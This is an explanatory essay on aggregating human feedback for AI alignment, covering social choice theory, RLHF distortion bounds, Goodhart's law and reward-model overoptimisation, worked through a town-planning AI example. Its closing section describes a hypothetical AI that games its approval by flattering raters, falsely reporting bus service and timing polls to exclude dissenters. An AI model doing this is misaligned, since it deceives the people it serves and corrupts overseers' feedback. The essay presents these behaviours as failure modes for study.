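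Smitha Milli and colleagues found a gap of this kind in an early 2023 study of Twitter, published as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). For several hundred users, they collected the posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and the newest posts from accounts the users followed, then asked the users about both. The algorithm's selection included more political posts that expressed anger and hostility towards the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked, although they liked its selection slightly better overall. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political posts users said they wanted, though it was a passable guide for other posts.

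The researchers also re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but tended to do so by removing posts from the other political side, which could leave people hearing mostly from those they agreed with. Somebody who values understanding her opponents might regret that feed too. The users' answers corrected one error in the clicks, but they were still preferences about posts, and didn't show what users thought a good political conversation should contain.

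### One word, several values

Asking people to name their values directly seems to avoid these problems. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described, in two to five sentences, how an AI language model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter.

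Most of the people who asked for truthfulness used a word such as "factual" or "accurate" without explaining it. Those who did explain wanted different things. Some asked for expert consensus or reliable sources. Others asked the AI to present all sides and let them decide, and one wanted multiple worldviews to have "equal weight". Still others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular, and complained of censorship or political correctness.

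People disagreed openly about other requests. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Many people also attached conditions to their requests, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it. A choice between two answers would not record these conditions.

The answers were quick, averaging about 40 words, and the median respondent finished the whole survey of around 20 questions in 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as what came to mind first, so the 51% who didn't mention truthfulness may well care about it. Two people who coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also doesn't report how many people held each idea of truth, and somebody who asked for reliable sources might be equally happy with a survey of all sides. The study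 shows that the word covers different demands, but not how many people would be unhappy with any one of them.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also suggest that chatbots still make things up because training fails to identify what people want. That doesn't follow, because developers may know that people want accuracy but not yet know how to provide it.

Their main finding still creates a practical problem for anyone turning a shared value into an instruction. Suppose three people all vote that AI should be truthful, then ask a chatbot whether fluoride in drinking water is safe. The first wants expert consensus and expects a plain answer with sources. The second wants every worldview to have equal weight, so expects a debate and would think the plain answer biased. The third wants to hear the objections that experts dismiss and would call their absence censorship.

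## What is lost when many answers become one objective?

Even if every resident has thought carefully and means the same thing by the same words, the town's AI still needs an aggregation rule to turn thousands of answers into one plan. Sensible rules can produce different winners from the same answers. In this invented example, the council can afford one project, and 100 residents rank the three candidate projects.

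| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Late bus | Road repairs | Crossing |
| 35 | Crossing | Road repairs | Late bus |
| 25 | Road repairs | Crossing | Late bus |

If the project with the most first places wins, the town gets a late bus. If the council holds a run-off between the two leaders, the crossing wins 60 to 40, because the residents who wanted repairs prefer it to the bus. But in head-to-head votes, repairs would beat the bus 60 to 40 and the crossing 65 to 35. The residents' answers are the same under all three rules, so "what the public wants" has no definite meaning here until someone chooses a rule.

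### Majorities that go round in a circle

Repairs might seem the fairest choice, since a majority prefers them to either rival. But sometimes no option can claim that. Suppose the town consists of three equal groups with these rankings:

- late bus, crossing, repairs
- crossing, repairs, late bus
- repairs, late bus, crossing

Two-thirds of residents prefer the bus to the crossing, two-thirds prefer the crossing to repairs, and two-thirds prefer repairs to the bus. Every resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever project the AI chooses, two-thirds of residents would vote to replace it with another. If the council votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

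A reward model can't represent this cycle, because it gives each option a single score. If the bus scores higher than the crossing and the crossing higher than repairs, the bus must also score higher than repairs. A model fitted to these residents' choices would give all three projects the same score, just as it would for a town where nobody cared which one the council built.

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that take any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce a group ranking without cycles. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

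- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers the bus to the crossing, so does the group ranking.
- **Independence.** The group's order for the bus and the crossing depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place repairs.
- **No dictator.** There is no single person whose preferences always prevail.

The theorem shows that every rule will break at least one condition for some set of rankings, though such sets may be rare in practice. It doesn't show that voting is pointless or that all rules are equally bad, and it doesn't apply when people's rankings follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose residents are choosing how much to spend on buses, and each likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite. Then majority preferences don't form a cycle, and the median favourite can't lose a head-to-head vote.

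Arrow's rules also take only rankings as input. If the council knew how much each project was worth to each resident, on a scale that meant the same for everyone, it could rank the projects by average utility and satisfy versions of all three conditions reworded to apply to utilities.

### How strongly people feel

A count of votes can miss that information even when there are only two options. Suppose the council must choose between new paving and a late bus, and three residents would rate them like this:

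| | New paving (A) | Late bus (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Two office workers, each | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Night cleaner | 0 | 1 |
| **Average utility** | **0.40** | **0.67** |

The paving wins the vote 2 to 1, but the bus gives much higher average utility because the cleaner needs a way home and the office workers barely mind which they get. Comparing the averages assumes that 0.5 means the same to all three people. It also assumes that average utility is the right standard, which is a moral question that a vote can't settle.

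Inconsistent answers can help recover some of the lost information. The Bradley–Terry model used in RLHF predicts that people waver more when two options are worth nearly the same to them. With a number β to set how reliably they pick the option they like more, the rule for one person is:

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(A) − u(B)))

Here u(A) and u(B) are that person's utilities for A and B. When β is low, their choices are noisy, and when it is high, they nearly always choose the option they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. The table applies the formula to the same three residents.

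| β | Each office worker chooses paving | Cleaner chooses paving | Expected share for paving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 42% |
| 10 | 73% | almost never | 49% |
| 20 | 88% | almost never | 59% |
| No noise | 100% | never | 67% |

At β = 5, the office workers often pick the bus because they only slightly prefer the paving, and the bus ranks above the paving. At β = 20, they nearly always pick the paving, so their mild preference counts almost as much as the cleaner's strong one.

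The same reasoning can apply to the earlier poll in which lukewarm supporters of a late bus lost their measured majority. Such a poll is a poor measure of how many people favour each option, but it may be a better guide to which option would leave residents better off on average. That holds only if people waver because they value the options almost equally. The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues supports that assumption, but people also give inconsistent answers when they are tired.

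An even split is also ambiguous. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each person makes one comparison, the split could come from a population that doesn't care or from one divided between two sides that care a great deal.

Developers could ask people how strongly they feel, but many people find it hard to put a number on how good an answer is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking what they would pay for it. Money is a familiar unit, but £10 means much less to a rich person than to a poor one. Halpern and colleagues describe less direct methods, such as recording how long people take to answer. They also report that, under certain assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons from each person can be enough to identify the types of voter and how common each type is.

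### The mythical user

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility users can lose when an AI learns from comparisons like these. They describe RLHF as building a "mythical user" whose single set of utilities best explains the choices of many different people. The AI then serves this user, who may not resemble any of them.

Their measure of the loss is called distortion. For any one population, divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility that the method delivers. The method's distortion is the highest value of this ratio across all possible populations:

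distortion = worst case of (best average utility ÷ average utility delivered)

A perfect method would have a distortion of 1. In the paving example, choosing the paving gives a ratio of 0.67 / 0.40, or about 1.7, so a method that chose it would have a distortion at least that high.

Gölz and colleagues first consider RLHF without any limit on how far the AI may drift from its starting behaviour. RLHF then picks the same winner as the Borda count, because developers adjust the scores until the model predicts the right number of wins for each option. An option that wins a larger share of its comparisons must therefore get a higher score. This holds if developers have enough data, let every option have its own score, and draw the two options in each comparison independently. Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes fit their scores in the same way.

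Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count for their food charity, but developers who use RLHF get nearly the same rule without choosing it. Among the 100 residents above, repairs win 62.5% of their comparisons, the crossing 47.5% and the bus 40%, so a reward model would favour repairs, the first choice of only a quarter of residents. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability over strong support. That can help find a compromise, but critics say it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

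The Borda count also breaks Arrow's independence condition, in a way that matters for language models. Suppose 55 residents prefer the crossing to an 11 p.m. bus, and 45 prefer the bus. The council then adds an 11.05 bus as a third option, which everyone likes slightly less than the 11 p.m. one. The crossing still wins 55% of its comparisons. The 11 p.m. bus wins 45% of its comparisons with the crossing and 100% of those with its near-copy, an average of 72.5%. Adding an option that nobody ranks first has therefore changed the winner from the crossing to the 11 p.m. bus.

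A language model can phrase the same answer in dozens of ways, so its training data may contain many near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but somebody has to decide what counts as similar.

### How bad can it get?

Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose an AI must choose from a long list of answers, and β is 4.6. For 19% of users, one special answer has a utility of 1 and every other answer has a utility of 0. The remaining 81% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for any other. But the small group's strong preference almost exactly balances the large group's weak one, so every answer wins about half its comparisons, and no method could find the special answer except by luck.

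Gölz and colleagues prove that, when the list is long, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is close to β/2 when β is large. They suggest 4.6 as an illustrative value, at which a user will, 1% of the time, pick the worst possible answer over the best. The formula then gives 2.34, so the best guarantee any method can offer is about 43% of the highest achievable average utility. More comparisons per user can help, but only if the method keeps track of which answers came from the same person.

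RLHF has a worse guarantee. Without a limit on drift, its distortion grows at least in proportion to β when β is large, but never exceeds the square of the unavoidable bound. That square is about 5.5 at β = 4.6. With a limit on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

Suppose nearly everyone in a town would love a tram (utility 1), mildly likes buses (0.1) and has no use for a heliport (0), while one resident in 1,000 wants only the heliport. Almost every survey question compares some option with the tram. But the AI's starting model almost never proposes a tram, and the limit on how far the AI can drift from that model keeps such proposals rare. In practice, the AI has to choose between buses and the heliport.

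At β = 10, the heliport wins about 0.10% of its comparisons with the tram because a few residents strongly support it, while buses win about 0.06%. The reward model therefore scores the heliport higher than buses, even though residents would choose buses 73% of the time in a direct comparison between the two. The AI proposes the heliport, and average utility is about 100 times lower than with buses. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed β, if the options in each comparison are not drawn independently.

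They find that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids this. It looks for a lottery over the options that no other permitted lottery would beat, on average, if people compared an option drawn from each, and it does so without scoring the options. In the three-way cycle it would give each project a one-third chance, and for the 100 residents it would always choose repairs. Its lottery at least ties with the best permitted one, and under the Bradley–Terry model a tie in votes limits how far apart two average utilities can be. Its distortion therefore matches the unavoidable bound of about β/2, with or without a limit on drift.

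These results are for the worst possible population, so they don't estimate how much today's chatbots lose. They assume that everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same β, that utilities run from 0 to 1, and that the AI has unlimited comparisons for one prompt at a time. The exponential result requires a large mismatch between the options people compare and those the AI's starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF does when the two match.

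A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, is more favourable to RLHF. In it, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study this mismatch when developers clip the rewards, and they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the subtitle. The worst cases are therefore a good reason to check what people are comparing, but they are weak evidence that RLHF usually fails.

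### What happens to minorities

A high average can still leave some groups badly served. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton study the method that averages people's moral priorities to guide a self-driving car. Their model has a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same priorities. Even when everybody answers honestly, the minority wins less than its proportional share of disputes. Applied to a minority of 30%, their model gives these results:

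| Cases on which the groups disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One-third | 28% |
| Half | 26% |
| Five-sixths | 13% |

The minority loses the most influence when it disagrees most with the majority. If the groups answer strategically, the majority can overstate its priorities just enough to cancel the minority's effect on the average, so it always wins once both sides settle on fixed strategies.

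Averaging honest answers still gives the minority more influence than a separate vote on each dilemma, which the majority would win every time. Whether either result is unfair depends on what the minority is owed. A group that makes up 30% of the population has a good claim to some influence over bus routes, but it is less clear that the group should decide 30% of disputes about whom a car hits.

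One way to give the minority exactly 30% is to pick a voter at random for each case and follow that person's preference. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, known as random dictatorship, as its main example of a method under which nobody gains by lying. But a decision could then depend entirely on someone whose view almost nobody shares.

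When an AI can give different people different answers, the groups need not compete. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning so that the same bound holds for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, trained each method on those comparisons, and measured the results on held-out ratings.

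Each method was judged by a ratio comparing the result for the group that did worst with the best single lottery for that group, where lower is better. The ratio averaged 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 with the new method. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, which was also better than ordinary Nash learning, because the lottery that suited people as a whole was bad for some groups.

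These losses are small, even though the simulated tasters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case where the theory guarantees nothing. This is useful evidence that real losses can be far below the worst case. But it comes from only four options, the main comparison didn't include RLHF, and the researchers had seen some of the ratings when they chose the groups. The solution also works only where different people can get different results, which is possible when a chatbot explains tax law to an accountant and a teenager, but not when the whole town shares one timetable.

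### Choosing the rule on purpose

Every system that learns from many people uses some aggregation rule, so developers might as well choose one deliberately. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, to decide who gives feedback, what kind to collect, and how to combine it. Arrow's theorem is no objection to this, because developers need to know which condition each rule breaks to choose between rules.

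Bachmann and colleagues apply the same idea to every stage of building an AI, with different rules for different decisions. For choosing a short list of principles for a chatbot, they suggest methods used to elect committees, which can represent several groups at once. For setting a numerical limit, they suggest the median. If five residents propose maximum bus waits of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 minutes, the median is 20. If the resident who wants 10 minutes exaggerates and proposes 1, the average falls but the median stays at 20.

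They also propose testing finished systems against conditions like Arrow's. One test is whether taking part ever harms people. A tester could run the town's AI with and without Ruth's answers, and count how often she gets a plan she likes less when she answers. Another test is to run the AI without anyone's answers and check whether residents prefer the resulting plan to the one their answers produced. Treating everyone equally isn't enough, because an AI that ignores everyone also treats them equally.

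For a town that can choose only one plan at a time, the most useful suggestion is to judge fairness over a series of decisions. If the same 30% of residents lose every monthly vote, each result may look reasonable, but those residents have had no influence all year. A rule that tracked how often each group got its way could give them about three or four of the twelve decisions, ideally the ones they care about most.

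This work is still mostly theoretical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some links between the newer training methods and social choice theory appear only in preprints and are not yet settled practice. Bachmann and colleagues present no experiments and leave open who should count as a stakeholder. For example, if the late bus would also serve the next village, giving its residents a vote could change the winner under any of these rules except a dictatorship.

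## What happens when a system optimises the signal hard?

Suppose the town has settled on an aggregation rule and residents' preferences don't change. The AI can still go wrong by pursuing approval too hard. If it chooses among three plans that council officers wrote, the one with the highest approval is probably decent. If it searches a million plans of its own, the winner is more likely to have scored well for reasons other than merit, because a million plans include far more odd ones than three do.

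Optimisation pressure is a measure of how many options a system searches, or how far training moves it from its starting behaviour. A little pressure usually gives people more of what they want. How much is too much depends on how the signal differs from the preference behind it.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a signal can break its link with the goal.

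| Form | How the signal and the goal come apart | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| **Regressional** | The signal is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest signal also picks lucky noise. | The most popular plan of the year went to the vote on a sunny Friday. |
| **Extremal** | A relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. | More buses have always meant more approval, so the learned model predicts record approval for 90 buses an hour, which would block the high street. |
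| **Causal** | Someone changes the signal, or something linked to it, without changing the goal. | Fresh paint on the shelters raises approval but gets nobody home sooner. |
| **Adversarial** | Someone with other goals exploits the signal. | A taxi firm asks its drivers to vote against every plan with a late bus. |

The regressional and extremal forms can occur even if the AI only chooses from a list. The causal form requires the AI to intervene in the world, and the adversarial form requires someone else with an interest in the result, possibly someone the council pays. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if the council paid the bus company a bonus for every point of approval, the company might hand out free coffee on polling day.

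*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI systems, describes the regressional form as the easiest to overcome, because a system can allow for the noise. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because the relationship may look sound until the system leaves the observed range. For example, ten years of polls on 5 to 15 buses an hour would not show what happens at 90.

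### Luck in the winning score

The regressional form has a simple formula. Let V be how much residents really favour a plan and N the noise in the poll, so that the signal is S = V + N. All three are in points above or below the average plan. If V and N are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero, then:

E[V given S = s] = s × σV² / (σV² + σN²)

Here σV² is the variance of V, a measure of how widely plans differ in real merit, and σN² is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, half of any apparent gain is noise. A plan that polls 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average, and one that polls 20 points above is probably about 10 points better. The shortfall grows as the AI finds plans with higher scores.

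The plan with the highest signal can still be the best choice. If three plans poll 10, 6 and 2 points above average, the council should expect real merits of 5, 3 and 1, which puts them in the same order. It should still build the top plan, but promise residents less than the poll suggests.

The order can change if some polls are noisier than others. Suppose the plan at 10 points has few respondents, and its noise has three times the variance of real merit. Its expected merit is only 2.5 points. If the plan at 6 points has many respondents, and its noise has a third of the variance of real merit, its expected merit is 4.5 points. An AI that uses the signal as evidence would choose the second plan, while one that simply maximises the signal would choose the first.

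Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that if independent, normally distributed noise were the only problem, a higher signal would always mean a better result on average. Optimising harder could then disappoint people but never harm them.

Other kinds of noise are more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Both are more likely when the error has a long tail.

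To see why, suppose the real merit of plans has a standard deviation of 5 points. The poll measures merit perfectly, except that a software fault adds 40 points to one in every 1,000 plans at random. The AI always picks the plan with the highest score.

| Plans the AI searches | Average real merit of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 points |
| 100 | 11.4 points |
| 1,000 | 6.8 points |

With 100 plans, the fault usually affects none of them, and the AI finds a very good plan. With 1,000, the fault probably affects at least one, and an affected plan wins regardless of its merit. Searching ten times as many plans therefore gives the town a worse result, even though the fault is unrelated to the plans' content.

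### What the signal leaves out

A signal can also omit something people care about, as the town's monthly poll omits bridge maintenance. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective counts only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level.

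They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its floor. If bridge maintenance were still above its floor, for example, the robot could cut it slightly, spend the saving on buses and raise its score, so it would not have settled yet.

In one of their examples, the designer of a system that recommends posts cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but can put only two of these in the objective. Whichever two the designer picks, overall utility eventually falls below its starting level.

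The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a smaller example to test how general this result is. Suppose x is the quality of the bus service and y is the state of the bridges. Residents' utility is x + y, but the AI maximises only x. Neither can fall below zero, and the budget imposes this limit:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

In the best affordable outcome, x and y are both about 3.32 and the utility is 6.64. Suppose the town starts at x = 3 and y = 3, which leaves a little money unspent. The AI spends that first, then takes money from the bridges.

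| Bus service (x) | Bridges (y) | Residents' utility (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, the AI does what the council hoped, but by the last step it is giving up 0.70 units of bridge for 0.05 units of bus. If the town had started at x = 2 and y = 2, with a utility of 4, the same final state would have been a slight improvement. Residents would be better off than before despite their crumbling bridges, though the money could have bought them far more.

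Neth uses cases like this to correct Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of when optimisation does harm. Their condition, compactness, roughly requires that the feasible outcomes above any given level of utility be bounded, so a robot that keeps changing the outcome in any one direction must eventually run out of resources or push utility below that level. They prove that, if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, compactness holds if and only if optimising any incomplete objective can push utility below any given level.

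That proviso makes the condition too weak to predict harm. Compactness holds in the bridge example, yet the town that starts at (2, 2) gains, because bridges can't get worse than zero. If they could fall to −10, the AI would drive utility down to about −5.7. The theorem shows that optimisation would be terrible if the floors were low enough, but they may not be.

Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function that has a lowest possible value. Suppose the council rescales residents' utility to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how the outcomes rank. Compactness now fails, but the AI still abandons the bridges, and the town that started at (3, 3) is still worse off.

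Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible outcome keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. When it holds, an AI that fully optimises the proxy can't reach the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible outcome with that feature at its floor is worse than today. When it holds, full optimisation leaves people worse off than they started. Both towns satisfy Minimal Balance, but only the one that starts at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance.

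This is an improvement, partly because Actual Balance lets the council ask whether residents would accept the worst possible bridges in return for the best bus service the budget could buy. If the answer is no, the AI must not optimise approval to the limit.

Neth also calculates that optimising the proxy leaves residents about 2.4 units of utility worse off than the best affordable outcome would, so it would be worth giving up as much as that to find out what they really care about and optimise that instead. Compared with doing nothing, the town at (3, 3) loses 1.75 and the town at (2, 2) gains 0.25.

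Both models describe the long run, and neither predicts how soon the harm will occur. An AI that adjusts the budget slightly each month might take decades to reach the floor, or the council might replace the AI before then.

### Finding the turning point

Gao and colleagues measured the turn from improvement to harm in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and optimised language models against those smaller ones.

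One method they tested was best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The other was reinforcement learning. As pressure increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's own score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gold score followed this curve:

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the drift from the starting model, and α and β are numbers fitted to the results. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that value. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it still held when they raised n to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with log d in place of the last d.

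"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links α to the regressional form and β mainly to the extremal form. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, so a reward model learns to favour length and keeps favouring it after extra words stop helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

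Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but newer methods have the same problem. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these methods also get worse at high levels of drift, sometimes before the model has been trained on all the data once.

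Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much pressure a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift. If K is the smaller, the system could safely do more. If log M is the smaller, extra drift buys nothing and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. For best-of-n, this means that the number of candidate answers should grow roughly in line with the number of comparisons.

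Extra votes help only a little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40%, so a town that polled 500 times as many people would get only a somewhat better plan.

Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers. With the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the test can't distinguish between them. It does rule out gains proportional to M, which explained only 57%. The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's.

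Neither experiment involved human voters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a gold model can't capture the gap between what people choose and what they intend, so real systems have a source of error missing from these curves. The studies are strong evidence that optimising a learned model of preferences eventually backfires, but they don't show how much optimisation that takes when the judges are people.

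### A public vote under pressure

On Chatbot Arena, companies compete for real votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns millions of these votes into Bradley–Terry scores and publishes a ranking, which developers quote in their announcements.

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that ranked it second in the Arena. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers with plenty of emojis. The public could not download that version. The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they published a sample of the contests and changed their own rules. When they tested the public version, it ranked about thirty places lower.

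The gap shows that tuning for votes can win many more of them. It doesn't prove that the tuned version was worse to use, since visitors preferred its answers. But most visitors had read two answers once and didn't need to rely on either. The operators had already found in 2024 that length and formatting affect votes, and had introduced a ranking that adjusts for both.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the Llama 4 launch. They argued that a few large companies could try many versions and publish only the best score. The site's operators replied that any developer could test models before release and that they had announced this policy. They said a company isn't treated unfairly when another chooses to submit more versions, and they disputed some of the paper's figures.

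The critics are right that reporting only the best of many scores inflates the result. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, just by chance. New votes on the released model would remove this inflation, which supports the operators' position if they keep collecting votes. But new votes from the same kind of visitor would not correct for a taste for emojis. If a company learned from private testing how to please visitors in ways that don't help them, its model would keep that advantage.

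### Keeping the pressure in check

The simplest remedy is to optimise less. Developers of language models usually do this with a penalty for drift. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any level of drift, models had about the same gold score whether or not they were trained with the penalty. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The town could similarly limit how much money the AI may move each month.

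It is harder to know when to stop. Aouad and colleagues found the best amount of pressure using the gold scores, which no developer has in practice. Neth considers a less demanding rule, "chill optimization", which is to let the system run until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. The council would need to know only whether residents were better or worse off, but even that can be hard to tell. A neglected bridge may take ten years to fail, and if life in the town gets worse during a recession, the AI may not be to blame.

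Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted attributes fixed. In the town, this would mean a protected budget for bridges. If the AI can't change that budget and its objective weighs everything else correctly, any gain in its score is a gain for residents. This is a good remedy for omissions the council knows about, but it can't protect something nobody has thought of or something nobody can measure.

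#### More than one signal

Using several reward models makes it harder for a system to exploit the quirks of any one of them, especially if it must raise the lowest score instead of the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a related method that penalises answers for which the reward estimate is unreliable. The 90-bus plan would lose points because no past poll covered a similar plan.

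But five models trained on the same polls will all leave out the bridges. An engineer's inspection report would help much more than a sixth model, because it measures something the votes don't. Neth accepts that several proxies are better than one, but notes that they can still all miss a feature that is hard to measure.

#### Fresh votes

Developers can also collect new judgements on the system's latest behaviour and retrain the reward model on them. This mainly helps with the extremal form, because people now judge the unusual answers for which the old reward model had to extrapolate. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with new labels in each, should raise the final gold score by β × d × log k, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. They expected no improvement in the regressional form.

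Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small language models and a gold model in place of people. Overoptimisation generally shrank from round to round, and it shrank most when they added the new comparisons to the old ones. For most methods, the gains faded after three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Restarting each round from the original language model was safer than continuing from the latest one, which often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation.

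This is a reason for the town to hold a real poll before trusting the AI's prediction about any unusual plan. But more polls won't help with the bridges unless the council also changes the questions.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version of the remedy, the person does change the objective, regularly giving the robot a new one that counts whatever currently matters most for the resources it uses. At x = 4 and y = 2 in Neth's example, a little extra money would do four times as much good on bridges as on buses, so the council should switch the AI to bridges. If the person keeps choosing well and the robot moves slowly and wastes nothing, each step makes things better. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

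Neth objects that to know when to switch, the council must measure the bridges and how much residents care about them. If it could do that, it could have put them in the objective from the start. This is a convincing reply to the mathematical guarantee, but in practice a council can often tell that bridges have become urgent without being able to put a number on them.

#### Checks kept out of training

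*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers never to rely on a high reward-model score alone. It also recommends testing the finished system against human judgements kept out of training and on questions designed to make it fail. These tests would catch a language model that had learned to exploit its reward model, because the human judges would not share the reward model's errors.

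Checks on a system may share the errors of the people whose votes trained it. The small trials before OpenAI's sycophantic update did not reveal the fault because part of the fault was that users liked the model. A useful check needs to measure something other than users' approval, such as whether an answer was correct or whether passengers got home.

A check also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the council rejects plans until one passes a survey of 200 residents, the survey becomes one more signal that the AI is optimising, and the plan that passes may have done so by chance. The council can reduce this risk by using the survey once, near the end, and drawing a new sample of residents if the plan fails.

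## What if the system can change the answers it is judged by?

So far, the town's AI could exploit gaps between the poll and what residents want, but it could not change the residents themselves. A system that talks to people or runs services they use can also influence how they answer. If the AI writes the app's messages and chooses when the poll goes out, it can raise its approval in four ways besides producing a better plan.

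| Route | What the AI does | Does it meet the preference better? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the rater | It opens the poll by praising Ruth's thoughtful answers last month. | No. Ruth enjoys the compliment, but she has the same buses. |
| Misleading the rater | It reports that the late bus ran every night, when it ran on half of them. | No. Ruth only believes that it does. |
| Changing what the person wants | It persuades Ruth that repainted shelters matter more than late buses, then paints the shelters. | It meets her new preference and abandons her old one. |
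| Changing who is counted | It sends the poll at 10 a.m., when night-shift workers are asleep. | No. Some of the unhappiest residents have dropped out of the count. |

Changing who is counted can have a large effect on measured approval. Suppose 60 out of 100 residents approve of the plan. If 25 of the 40 who disapprove miss the poll, measured approval rises to 60 out of 75, or 80%, although nobody has changed their mind.

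The AI doesn't have to plan any of this. If approval happened to rise in a month when the poll went out at 10 a.m., training would make the AI more likely to choose that time again.

### Flattery that people like

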